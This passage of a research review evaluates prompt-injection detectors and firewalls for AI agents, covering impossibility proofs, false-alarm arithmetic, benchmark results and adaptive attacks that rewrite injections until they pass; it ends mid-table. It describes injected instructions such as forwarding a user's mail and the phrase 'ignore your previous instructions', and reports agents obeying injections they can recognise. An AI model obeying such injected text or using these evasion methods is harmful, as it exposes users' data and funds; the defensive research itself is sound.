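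Liu and colleagues then tested the filter with parts of the context removed. This made little difference on the fairly short tasks of AgentDojo, the test environment by Debenedetti and colleagues. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complex tasks, removing the user's request reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 36.7% to 28.3% and raised the success rate of fixed attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%. Removing the surrounding sentences reduced completed tasks to 16.7%. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but only because the filter deleted so much legitimate text. Context therefore helped mostly by preventing such deletions. Even with the full context, attacks that a program rewrote to get past the defence succeeded about 8% of the time.

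Giving a detector the user's request doesn't always help. In Liu's comparison, general-purpose models that received the request caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Sheltron gave false alarms much more often when it received the request, though its makers don't document that use and may not have trained it for that.

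Knowing the user's request does not always settle the question. If the user says "do whatever my accountant needs", a detector still has to establish whether an email came from the accountant. In OpenAI's example, the user had asked ChatGPT to look for anything about new employees, and the hostile email was about employees, so a detector that knew the task could reasonably have judged the email relevant. It would also have needed to know who wrote the email and whether the claimed authorisation existed.

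### What the formal results rule out

Some researchers have tried to prove that perfect detection is impossible. The proofs concern slightly different problems, and none of them predicts how often a real detector will fail.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can exist. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, fairly large amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in one of these puzzles. The model has time to solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the puzzle from a harmless prompt.

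The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that such puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They also wrote about harmful prompts from users, not tool outputs. But the difference in computing power between the detector and the main model is realistic, since companies choose small detectors to save money. A simple version of the same gap already exists in Google's Model Armor, which doesn't decode encoded text, although an agent often can.

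Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, studied filters on a model's output. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether a text violates it. If a model can produce any text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on text that would have a certain effect when run as a program is not, so any filter for it must misjudge infinitely many texts.

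Those texts could still be extremely rare in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, and that exact filtering remains possible in principle when texts have a maximum length, as they do in any real agent. Their analysis also doesn't cover attacks that combine several permitted pieces. They suggest controlling an agent's actions instead of judging text in advance, because a program that can observe and stop every action can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly.

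*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines the agent's model rather than the filter. The model converts trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best method would be wrong 5% of the time.

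Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the representations overlap in the model's deeper layers, where it makes its decisions. Their result also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides what the agent may do.

The same formula applies to a detector that reads only the text, if TV measures the distance between harmless and injected texts. "Please forward the March invoices to Priya" can appear in both groups, so TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable. The amount of unavoidable error depends on how often attackers write sentences that honest people also write, and researchers have to measure that frequency.

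### What small error rates add up to

An agent's session contains many tool outputs, so a detector with a low false-positive rate can still stop many harmless tasks. If the false-positive rate for one output is f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1% and every alarm stops the task, the detector stops about 18% of harmless tasks with 20 outputs (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

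| FPR for each output | Tasks stopped, 5 outputs | Tasks stopped, 20 outputs | Tasks stopped, 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

To stop no more than 5% of harmless tasks with 20 outputs each, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.26%.

The formula assumes that a false alarm on one output does not change the chance of a false alarm on the next. Liu's data allow a rough check, because the 339 harmless outputs come from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. One of Protect AI's detectors flagged 30.1% of the outputs. At that rate, the formula predicts an alarm in 71% of tasks, and the actual figure was 69%. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of outputs, for which the formula predicts 74%, but only 54% of tasks had an alarm.

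The second detector's alarms were probably concentrated in certain tasks. If a detector reacts to the format of one bank's messages, it will flag several outputs in every task that involves the bank and none elsewhere. This concentration and the differences in task length both lower the real figure, so the formula is a rough guide that often overestimates it.

Most alarms will be false if injections are rare. Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector flags 80% of injections and 1% of harmless outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, about 7%, are real. A person who reviews the alarms will see roughly twelve false ones for each real one and may well start approving the flagged outputs without much thought.

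The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. If one output in 100 contained an injection, 45% of alarms would be real, and at one in 10,000, less than 1% would be. Nobody has a reliable count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which searched a large copy of the public web for known patterns, describes its result as a lower bound, partly because a site can show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from ordinary crawlers. The rate also varies between users. Injections will be more common in the mailbox of an executive whom a criminal has targeted than on the average web page.

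Repeated attempts make it more likely that a detector misses an injection, just as longer sessions make a false alarm more likely. If a detector misses 5% of injections and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Independence matters even more here because a detector normally gives identical text an identical score, so 20 copies of one email have the same 5% chance of getting through as a single copy. The attacker has to vary the text to improve those odds, and one who learns from each failure can do better than 64%. But 20 attempts would also produce about 19 alarms, and a defender who noticed them could block the sender. The defender is less likely to notice them among hundreds of false alarms.

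### From a miss to harm

A missed injection does no harm by itself. The agent must also obey it, and no later barrier, such as a request for the user's confirmation, may stop the resulting action. The probability of harm is therefore:

P(harm) = P(miss) × P(agent obeys, given a miss) × P(no barrier stops it, given both)

If the detector misses 20% of injections, the agent obeys 10% of those it receives, and the barrier fails half the time, then 1% of attacks cause harm. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at those odds would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail at the second of these steps, because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. For some of the rest, a later check looks for information about to leave the conversation.

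The words "given a miss" in the formula matter because a developer who simply multiplies a detector's average miss rate by an agent's average rate of obedience assumes that the two are unrelated. Suppose half of all attacks are crude, and the detector misses 2% of them and the agent obeys 2%. The other half are subtle, and both rates are 50%. Each rate then averages 26%, and multiplying the averages gives about 7%, but 12.5% of attacks get past both the detector and the agent, nearly all of them subtle.

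However, wording that gets past a detector may work less well on the agent. When Jia and colleagues optimised attacks against their own detector, it missed slightly more of them, but the attacks became much less effective at controlling the model.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, gave fifteen models a task to carry out on each page and separately asked them whether the page contained an attack. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same injection in the separate test. So a model can recognise an attack when asked about it and still obey it while working on something else. A separate check with the same model would have caught most of the injections it followed, but strong detectors in this benchmark also rejected many harmless pages. Some models fail at both steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, both missed the injection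 and followed it on 18.95% of the pages.

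## Tests of detectors against fixed attacks

Some detection errors are unavoidable, and testing is the only way to find out how many a real detector makes. Most published tests use fixed attacks, which are hostile texts written in advance that don't change in response to the detector. These tests are easy to repeat, and they test every detector on the same texts. But the scores depend heavily on which texts are used. One open detector caught 95% of the injections in one public collection and 2% of those in another.

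### Four benchmarks

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates workplaces, banks and travel agencies, and includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task. Tau-bench simulates customer-service agents that work with the databases of a shop and an airline. It measures how well agents do their jobs, so researchers who want to test security with it have to add the attacks themselves.

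InjecAgent gives the model a ready-made tool response containing an attack that aims either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. The responses never change, so the benchmark can't measure whether a defence also stops the agent from doing useful work. BIPIA inserts hostile instructions into emails, tables and programming advice that a model has to use to answer a question, and doesn't involve an agent.

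The texts also differ in layout. AgentDojo's tools return records in YAML, a format that puts a label before each value. Tau-bench's tools return JSON, which uses brackets and quotation marks, and many of the BIPIA texts are ordinary emails. Some detectors react strongly to the format, though it would hardly matter to a human reader.

### How Liu obtained harmless and injected outputs

In October 2026, Liu published the most detailed comparison of detectors on the texts that agents read. It covers fifteen open detectors and two general-purpose models used as judges. Each of these two models received the user's request and one tool output, and judged whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

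To count false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. Liu got them without using a language model. A program executed AgentDojo's correct tool calls in an environment without attacks and recorded the 339 clean outputs from 97 tasks.

To collect injected outputs, Liu placed an attack everywhere AgentDojo lets an attacker write and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version and as harmless if it was identical. In the calendar example, the call that lists the week's entries would return different text the second time because of the stranger's description, while the call that books the meeting would return the same confirmation.

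Liu first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text. It failed because AgentDojo wraps long text onto new lines when it writes YAML, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. A tester who missed this would have counted correct detections as false alarms.

The replay used three attack templates and produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. For tau-bench, Liu replayed 675 tasks to get 1,533 harmless outputs. Liu then added InjecAgent's attack instructions to product names, which an attacker could plausibly write because sellers control them on an online marketplace. This produced 584 injected outputs. The BIPIA set had 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 injected ones.

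### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo outputs, but it also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. An agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones, so a company that screened them all would have to raise the threshold to keep the agent usable. Liu therefore adjusted each threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, then counted the injections it caught.

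At that setting, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections. It had scored some harmless outputs, such as the password confirmation, so high that the threshold had to exceed the scores of nearly all the injections.

Even the 73.1% overstates how often PIGuard recognised an injection, because it also flagged many of the same outputs when they were clean. Liu's figures imply that 144 of the 339 AgentDojo outputs include text an attacker could write, and that PIGuard flagged about 61 of those 144 (roughly 42%) before any injection was added.

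In the table, the first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three give the TPR at an FPR of 1% on the relevant benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | Tau-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
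| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Not reported | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

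Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-bench, with hardly any false alarms, but it missed 18% of the AgentDojo injections and most of the BIPIA ones. Prismor did nearly as well on AgentDojo but caught only 15.2% of injections on tau-bench. Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on tau-bench. Liu repeated the AgentDojo test with five other attack templates. PIGuard caught 7.9% of those attacks and Horizon-Labs caught 87.9%, so the choice of template doesn't explain the gap between them.

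Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a company that chose its detector from a BIPIA ranking would have done about as well on AgentDojo by choosing at random. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, which could be chance with only fifteen detectors.

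The AgentDojo rates are less precise than they look. An output counts as harmless only if the attack left it unchanged, so the 585 harmless outputs are 195 distinct texts, each counted once for every attack template. One per cent of 195 is about two, so the threshold depends on one or two unusual texts. For the Llama judge, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's runs from 0.0% to 4.4%, so there is little doubt about its poor result. Liu also set each threshold using the test's own harmless outputs, which overstates the detectors' performance because a company would have to choose a threshold in advance.

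Simple filters can err in the opposite direction. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the three basic offline detectors in *pikit*, their testing toolkit from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The detectors had perfect precision, meaning that every text they flagged was an injection, but low recall (another name for TPR), so they missed many injections.

### False alarms and stopped tasks

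False alarms were much more consistent than detection rates. The rank correlation between detectors' false alarms on AgentDojo and on tau-bench was 0.67, although the two benchmarks have different authors, tools and formats. This is useful because a company can measure false alarms on its own tools' outputs without any attacks.

Testing a detector on ordinary prose can greatly understate how often it flags harmless outputs from agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the tau-bench ones, even though none of the flagged outputs contained instructions.

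PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean AgentDojo outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of tasks, fewer than the 71% expected if alarms were independent. As with the first version of Prompt Guard, the alarms probably clustered in certain kinds of task, since the 100 flagged outputs came from only 58 tasks. A user who mostly needed those kinds of task would have more of them stopped than the average suggests.

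Small changes in how text is presented to a detector can remove many false alarms. When Liu stripped the YAML labels from the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its TPR at the default threshold hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a marker for the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless tau-bench outputs when they carried the general marker "other", and 4.4% when they carried the marker for tool results. A developer who gets such a setting wrong could easily conclude that the detector is useless.

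Cleaner formatting did not rescue the weak detectors, though. Without the labels, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% FPR.

### What the detectors had trained on

According to Liu, the reversals occur because a detector works on texts whose form resembles that of its training texts. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published information to check this.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no attacks from the test half in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% score comes only from the test half. But the attacks in both halves came from the same generator and were inserted into the same kinds of text, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails were in the training data. The score therefore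 mainly measures how well PIGuard handles inputs similar to those it trained on.

PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than as parts of tool outputs. All 62 also appear in Liu's tau-bench product names. There, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on the exact words gave it no advantage when they appeared in an unfamiliar setting.

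Horizon-Labs, by contrast, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant datasets and found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The detector still led on both agent benchmarks.

This is good evidence that overlap with BIPIA inflated PIGuard's score. The broader claim about form is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Prismor's makers trained it on prompts, yet it caught 72.2% of AgentDojo injections. Liu suggests this is because AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model with phrases like "ignore your previous instructions", as direct injections do. That doesn't explain why Sheltron, whose makers trained it on agent inputs, caught only 20.1% on AgentDojo. The searches also find only exact copies, so they could have missed paraphrased attacks.

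### Why mozilla.ai recommended PIGuard

Less than a year earlier, in November 2025, mozilla.ai compared ten injection detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* PIGuard caught 96% of the injected emails and 94% of the injected tables, and mozilla.ai described it as the only detector that performed consistently well on both.

The two evaluations agree about BIPIA, where Liu measured 95.1%, but disagree about what that figure implies for an agent. mozilla.ai presented the test as using unfamiliar material that none of the detectors had been built specifically for, but PIGuard had trained on BIPIA inputs. The test also could not reveal PIGuard's trouble with tool outputs, because the test's harmless examples were prompts from the WildGuardMix collection.

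PIGuard's precision on the email test was 79%, so 21% of the texts it flagged were harmless. With 11,250 injected emails and 11,248 harmless prompts, that works out to about 2,900 false alarms, or a quarter of the harmless prompts. The table test gives almost the same figure. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of BIPIA's own harmless texts at its default threshold, but this low false-alarm rate didn't extend to prompts or tool outputs.

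mozilla.ai's results also contain a warning about choosing a detector from a single type of text. A detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the injected emails and 2% of the injected tables. ProtectAI v2 went from 58% to 4%.

### When the test resembles the training data

The problem extends beyond PIGuard. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained new detectors on 18 datasets to measure how much the usual way of testing exaggerates detector performance. These detectors use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

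Detectors are usually tested on examples from the same datasets as their training examples. Fomin compared this with a stricter test, which trains the detector on all datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. It was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Three other language models showed gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

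Many of the datasets consist entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless texts, so a detector can score well by learning to recognise the dataset. This is easy to learn, since a separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods for reducing detectors' reliance on the source dataset, and none came close to eliminating this reliance.

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, also tested released detectors on the collection's indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, while ProtectAI v2 caught 8% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks overall, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 82.4% of harmless texts.

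Training on users' own messages leaves a similar gap. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that most of the guardrail models it tested judged tool calls well when the user's request was malicious, but significantly worse when an injection had prompted the call.

### Attack goals that most detectors miss

Every attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. The attacks in BIPIA have a wider range of goals, and Liu used them to see which kinds get past the detectors at a 1% false positive rate.

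Nearly all of the detectors missed most attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated and apparently harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, helped by its BIPIA training. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. These misses matter less in themselves, because answering an unrelated question does less damage than making a bank transfer. But they fit the finding in *Confidently Wrong* that harmless wording lowers a detector's score, and an attacker can word a damaging request politely too.

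Other attacks change how the agent carries out the user's own task, for instance by making it give the answer in an encoded form. Sheltron caught 87% of these, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. But on one group of attacks in programming advice, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge caught 61%. Running both would therefore cover more attack goals than either alone, but it would also produce two sets of false alarms and require running a much larger model on every tool output.

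The judge's 1% may be due more to its instructions than to the model. Liu asked it about actions and tasks that the user hadn't requested, and tried only one wording. Fomin tried four wordings with a Llama model, which caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on the wording. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall, and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

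### How far the detection rates carry over

AgentDojo and tau-bench return tidy records from invented databases. Real web pages and documents are messier, and since formatting alone can change the false-positive rate severalfold, the exact percentages will differ in practice. Liu also chose where to insert the attacks in tau-bench, and a detector that does well on attacks in product names might do worse on those in customer reviews.

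The paper has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, so others can repeat the tests. The main difference between PIGuard's scores is too large to be the result of small errors.

Liu calls the detection rates upper bounds because an attacker who knew which detector was in use could revise an attack until it passed. These bounds hold only for a given set of tools and texts, and a detector may do much better on another set. Sheltron's detection rate, for example, was 20.1% on one benchmark and 95.2% on another. The warning about attackers doesn't apply to the false-alarm rates, which come from texts that no attacker has altered.

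### Rewriting tool outputs instead of flagging them

A filter that removes only the suspicious part of a tool output, as CAD does, could be less disruptive than one that drops the whole output. In October 2025, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested two filters of this kind in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, one on each side of the tool, which they call firewalls. Each is a language model with a fixed prompt and needs no special training.

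The first, the Minimizer, filters what the agent sends to a tool. It uses the user's task and the tool's description to remove any information from the call's arguments that the task doesn't require. If the stranger's calendar entry led the agent to paste private emails into a meeting request, the Minimizer should delete the emails before the request went out. It offers little protection against a harmful call that contains no unnecessary information.

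The Sanitizer receives the user's task and the tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. The agent gets only the rewritten version. In the calendar example, the Sanitizer would ideally keep the time and title of the stranger's meeting and remove the instruction to forward mail.

The table gives results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent. An ordinary detector screens the tool outputs.

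| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo | Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| AgentDojo | Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Tau-bench | None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
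| Tau-bench | Detector | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Tau-bench | Sanitizer | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the Sanitizer stopped every attack by itself, so adding the Minimizer only reduced the number of tasks completed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also added data-stealing attacks to tau-bench. The detector stopped all of those too, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its tasks without an attack. False alarms could explain such a low rate, since Liu's figures show that ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 80.3% of harmless tau-bench tasks.

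The tools in the other two benchmarks have no arguments to trim, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues used only the Sanitizer. On InjecAgent, it reduced the success rate of the basic attacks from 8.3% to 0.3%. On Agent Security Bench, where agents split a job into two parts and choose tools for each, the rate fell from 68.8% to 16.3%.

These rates were the lowest, or tied for the lowest, among the defences compared on each benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their summary, but the 16.3% rate contradicts that. They attribute the 16.3% to the benchmark, because some of its hostile tools do nothing harmful and the scoring counts any use of them as a successful attack.

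With the Sanitizer, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks without attacks was about nine percentage points lower, although the margins of error are wide. The researchers examined nine tasks on which performance dropped repeatedly, and attributed the drop to deleted information in two and to mistakes by the agent in seven. Rewriting every tool output also takes more computation than scoring it with a small detector. The system generated 2.67 times as much text as it did without a defence.

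### What is wrong with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that if a plain prompt can stop nearly every attack in these benchmarks, the attacks are too weak to show that simple firewalls have solved the problem. Many of the attacks carry obvious signs, such as fixed tags, that make them easy to spot. A good score may therefore mean only that a defence can handle crude attacks.

They also found faults in the benchmarks' scoring. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill it has to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. The scoring of other tasks is too strict. In one, the agent has to send someone a summary, and it fails if that person receives more than one new message, even if one is the right summary. After the researchers fixed such problems, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under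 one attack, up from 60.9%.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, then counts their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate in their test fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent can also get full marks for usefulness by calling every available tool, even if it doesn't complete the task.

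Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and the original Agent Security Bench results for security evaluations, and use a corrected version of AgentDojo. The scoring faults don't affect Liu's comparison, which uses the benchmarks' tool calls and attack texts but not their scores for the agent. The attacks are weak, but detectors should find such obvious injections easy, so if anything this makes a TPR of 2% look worse.

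### Commercial detectors

Liu tested only models that anyone can download, some of which require accepting a licence. Companies that buy a filter from AWS, Microsoft or Check Point have much less evidence they can trust, because most public tests of those products come from competitors.

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), a paper mainly about a new attack, includes the closest thing to an agent test. On AgentDojo's default attacks, Lakera Guard reduced the attack success rate from 24.6% to 3.1%, but the paper gives neither the number of cases nor a margin of error. In the same test, simply repeating the user's instruction to the model reduced the rate to 2.3%. Since such a simple defense also works against these attacks, the test gives a buyer little evidence of how good a detector is.

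In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's DKnownAI Guard with three well-known products in April 2026. They sent each product 1,018 texts from eight public datasets, of which human reviewers had labelled 852 harmful and 166 harmless. DKnownAI Guard blocked 96.5% of the harmful texts, Lakera Guard 95.3%, AWS Bedrock Guardrails 87.2% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 83.9%.

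Most of these datasets contain prompts that a user might type, including requests for hateful or violent material, so the scores show little about performance on tool outputs. A product also got credit for blocking a text, whatever the reason. The false-positive rates, between 9.6% and 14.5%, probably overstate the problem because the harmless texts were borderline cases from collections of harmful ones.

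Another vendor's test produced very different results. GuardionAI's undated *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* also ranks the company's own product first, with a TPR of 84.6%. It reports 27.9% for Microsoft's Prompt Shield, 10.7% for Google's Model Armor and 5.7% for Bedrock Guardrails.

| | Harmful texts caught, Li and colleagues | Harmless texts flagged, Li and colleagues | Injections caught, GuardionAI | Harmless texts flagged, GuardionAI |
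|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 83.9% | 14.5% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| The tester's own product | 96.5% | 9.6% | 84.6% | 16.3% |

Bedrock's detection rate differs by a factor of fifteen between the two tests. The table shows part of the reason. Bedrock flagged far more harmless texts in the first test, which suggests different settings, more suspicious-looking texts or both. Li and colleagues also included harmful requests of every kind, while the other test did not. Neither figure would help a customer predict how well Bedrock would do on their own tools.

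Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise this kind of comparison, writing that published evaluations often tune the threshold separately for each dataset or don't disclose it. They work for Constellation Network, which sells a detector. They tested that detector on 12,111 examples from 16 public benchmarks. According to Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*, the detector catches about 95% of injection attempts at a false positive rate of 1%.

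This claim is easier to interpret than most because it includes the false positive rate. But the test uses cross-validation, so the detector is tested on each example after training on others from the same benchmarks. Goehausen and Sousa ran an extra check that keeps near-identical examples from being split between the training and test sets, but every benchmark still appears in both. In Fomin's experiments, detectors scored almost perfectly when the training and test sets shared benchmarks, and did markedly worse on a dataset they hadn't trained on.

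None of these vendor comparisons reports how often a commercial product flags harmless tool outputs, or how many tasks it would stop. Customers could find out with Liu's method, by recording what their tools return during tasks known to be harmless and sending those texts to the product. A few hundred outputs would reveal a false positive rate of 30%, but would be too few to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%.

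## Tests in which the attacker adapts

A real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again. In the calendar example, the stranger could send a second invitation with politer wording, then a third that resembles a note from the personnel department. Fixed tests don't measure how a defence handles such revisions, so a defence that blocks every text in one may still fail against a real attacker.

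An attack that adapts can succeed far more often than a fixed one. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had a program rewrite the attack up to 800 times for each case, and it succeeded in 75% of them.

Fixed tests also stop being informative as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between the models.

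### Tries, feedback and a budget

An adaptive test runs as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one worked, keeps the most promising and uses them to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues describe four ways of doing this:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording should help. It needs the most access, and they found it unreliable on language models.
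- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and gets a reward for those that work, so it improves with practice.
- A search attack resembles breeding. A language model produces variations on the best texts so far, and the program discards the failures.
- Human attackers do the same with their own judgement, and often find ideas that the programs miss.

Knowing only whether an attack succeeded gives the attacker little guidance for scoring a text, because nearly all early attempts fail and a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. The search program therefore also received the agent's output, which another language model rated from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal.

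A success rate means little without the budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets. As the formula for repeated attempts showed, even a small chance per try adds up. The rate can also be measured per attempt or per scenario. Suppose an attacker makes 100 tries at each of ten scenarios and succeeds 20 times, always in the same two scenarios. The attacker has succeeded in 2% of attempts but broken 20% of scenarios, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

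Researchers learned to test defences against attackers who adapt by studying image-recognition systems, which an attacker can fool by altering an image slightly. Variants of known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model researchers have forgotten this lesson, because most papers reuse lists of old attacks or run a generic attack program not adapted to the defence.

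### Twelve defences

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for most of them.

Two of the twelve defenses protect against jailbreaks by the user rather than injections. Among the others, Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt, and another defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

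Keeping the design of a defence called MELON secret helped somewhat, but most attacks still got through. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked and 95% of the time with a full one.

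The "more than 90%" figure also depends on which model runs the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across the defences. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

### Four detectors

Four of the twelve defences were detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo's simulated workplace, chat service and travel agency. They left out AgentDojo's simulated bank because they considered it less realistic.

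After each try, the attacker's search program received the detector's confidence score, whether the detector had flagged the text, and the agent's output. It had no access to the internals of the detector or the agent's model. The figures are attack success rates, so they measure the detector and the agent together.

In this table, the results for the fixed attack and the tasks completed are from an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks are AgentDojo's ordinary ones, so they show how much the detector interferes with the user's work.

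| Detector | Fixed attack | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama 3.3 70B | Search, MetaSecAlign 70B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% | 39% |
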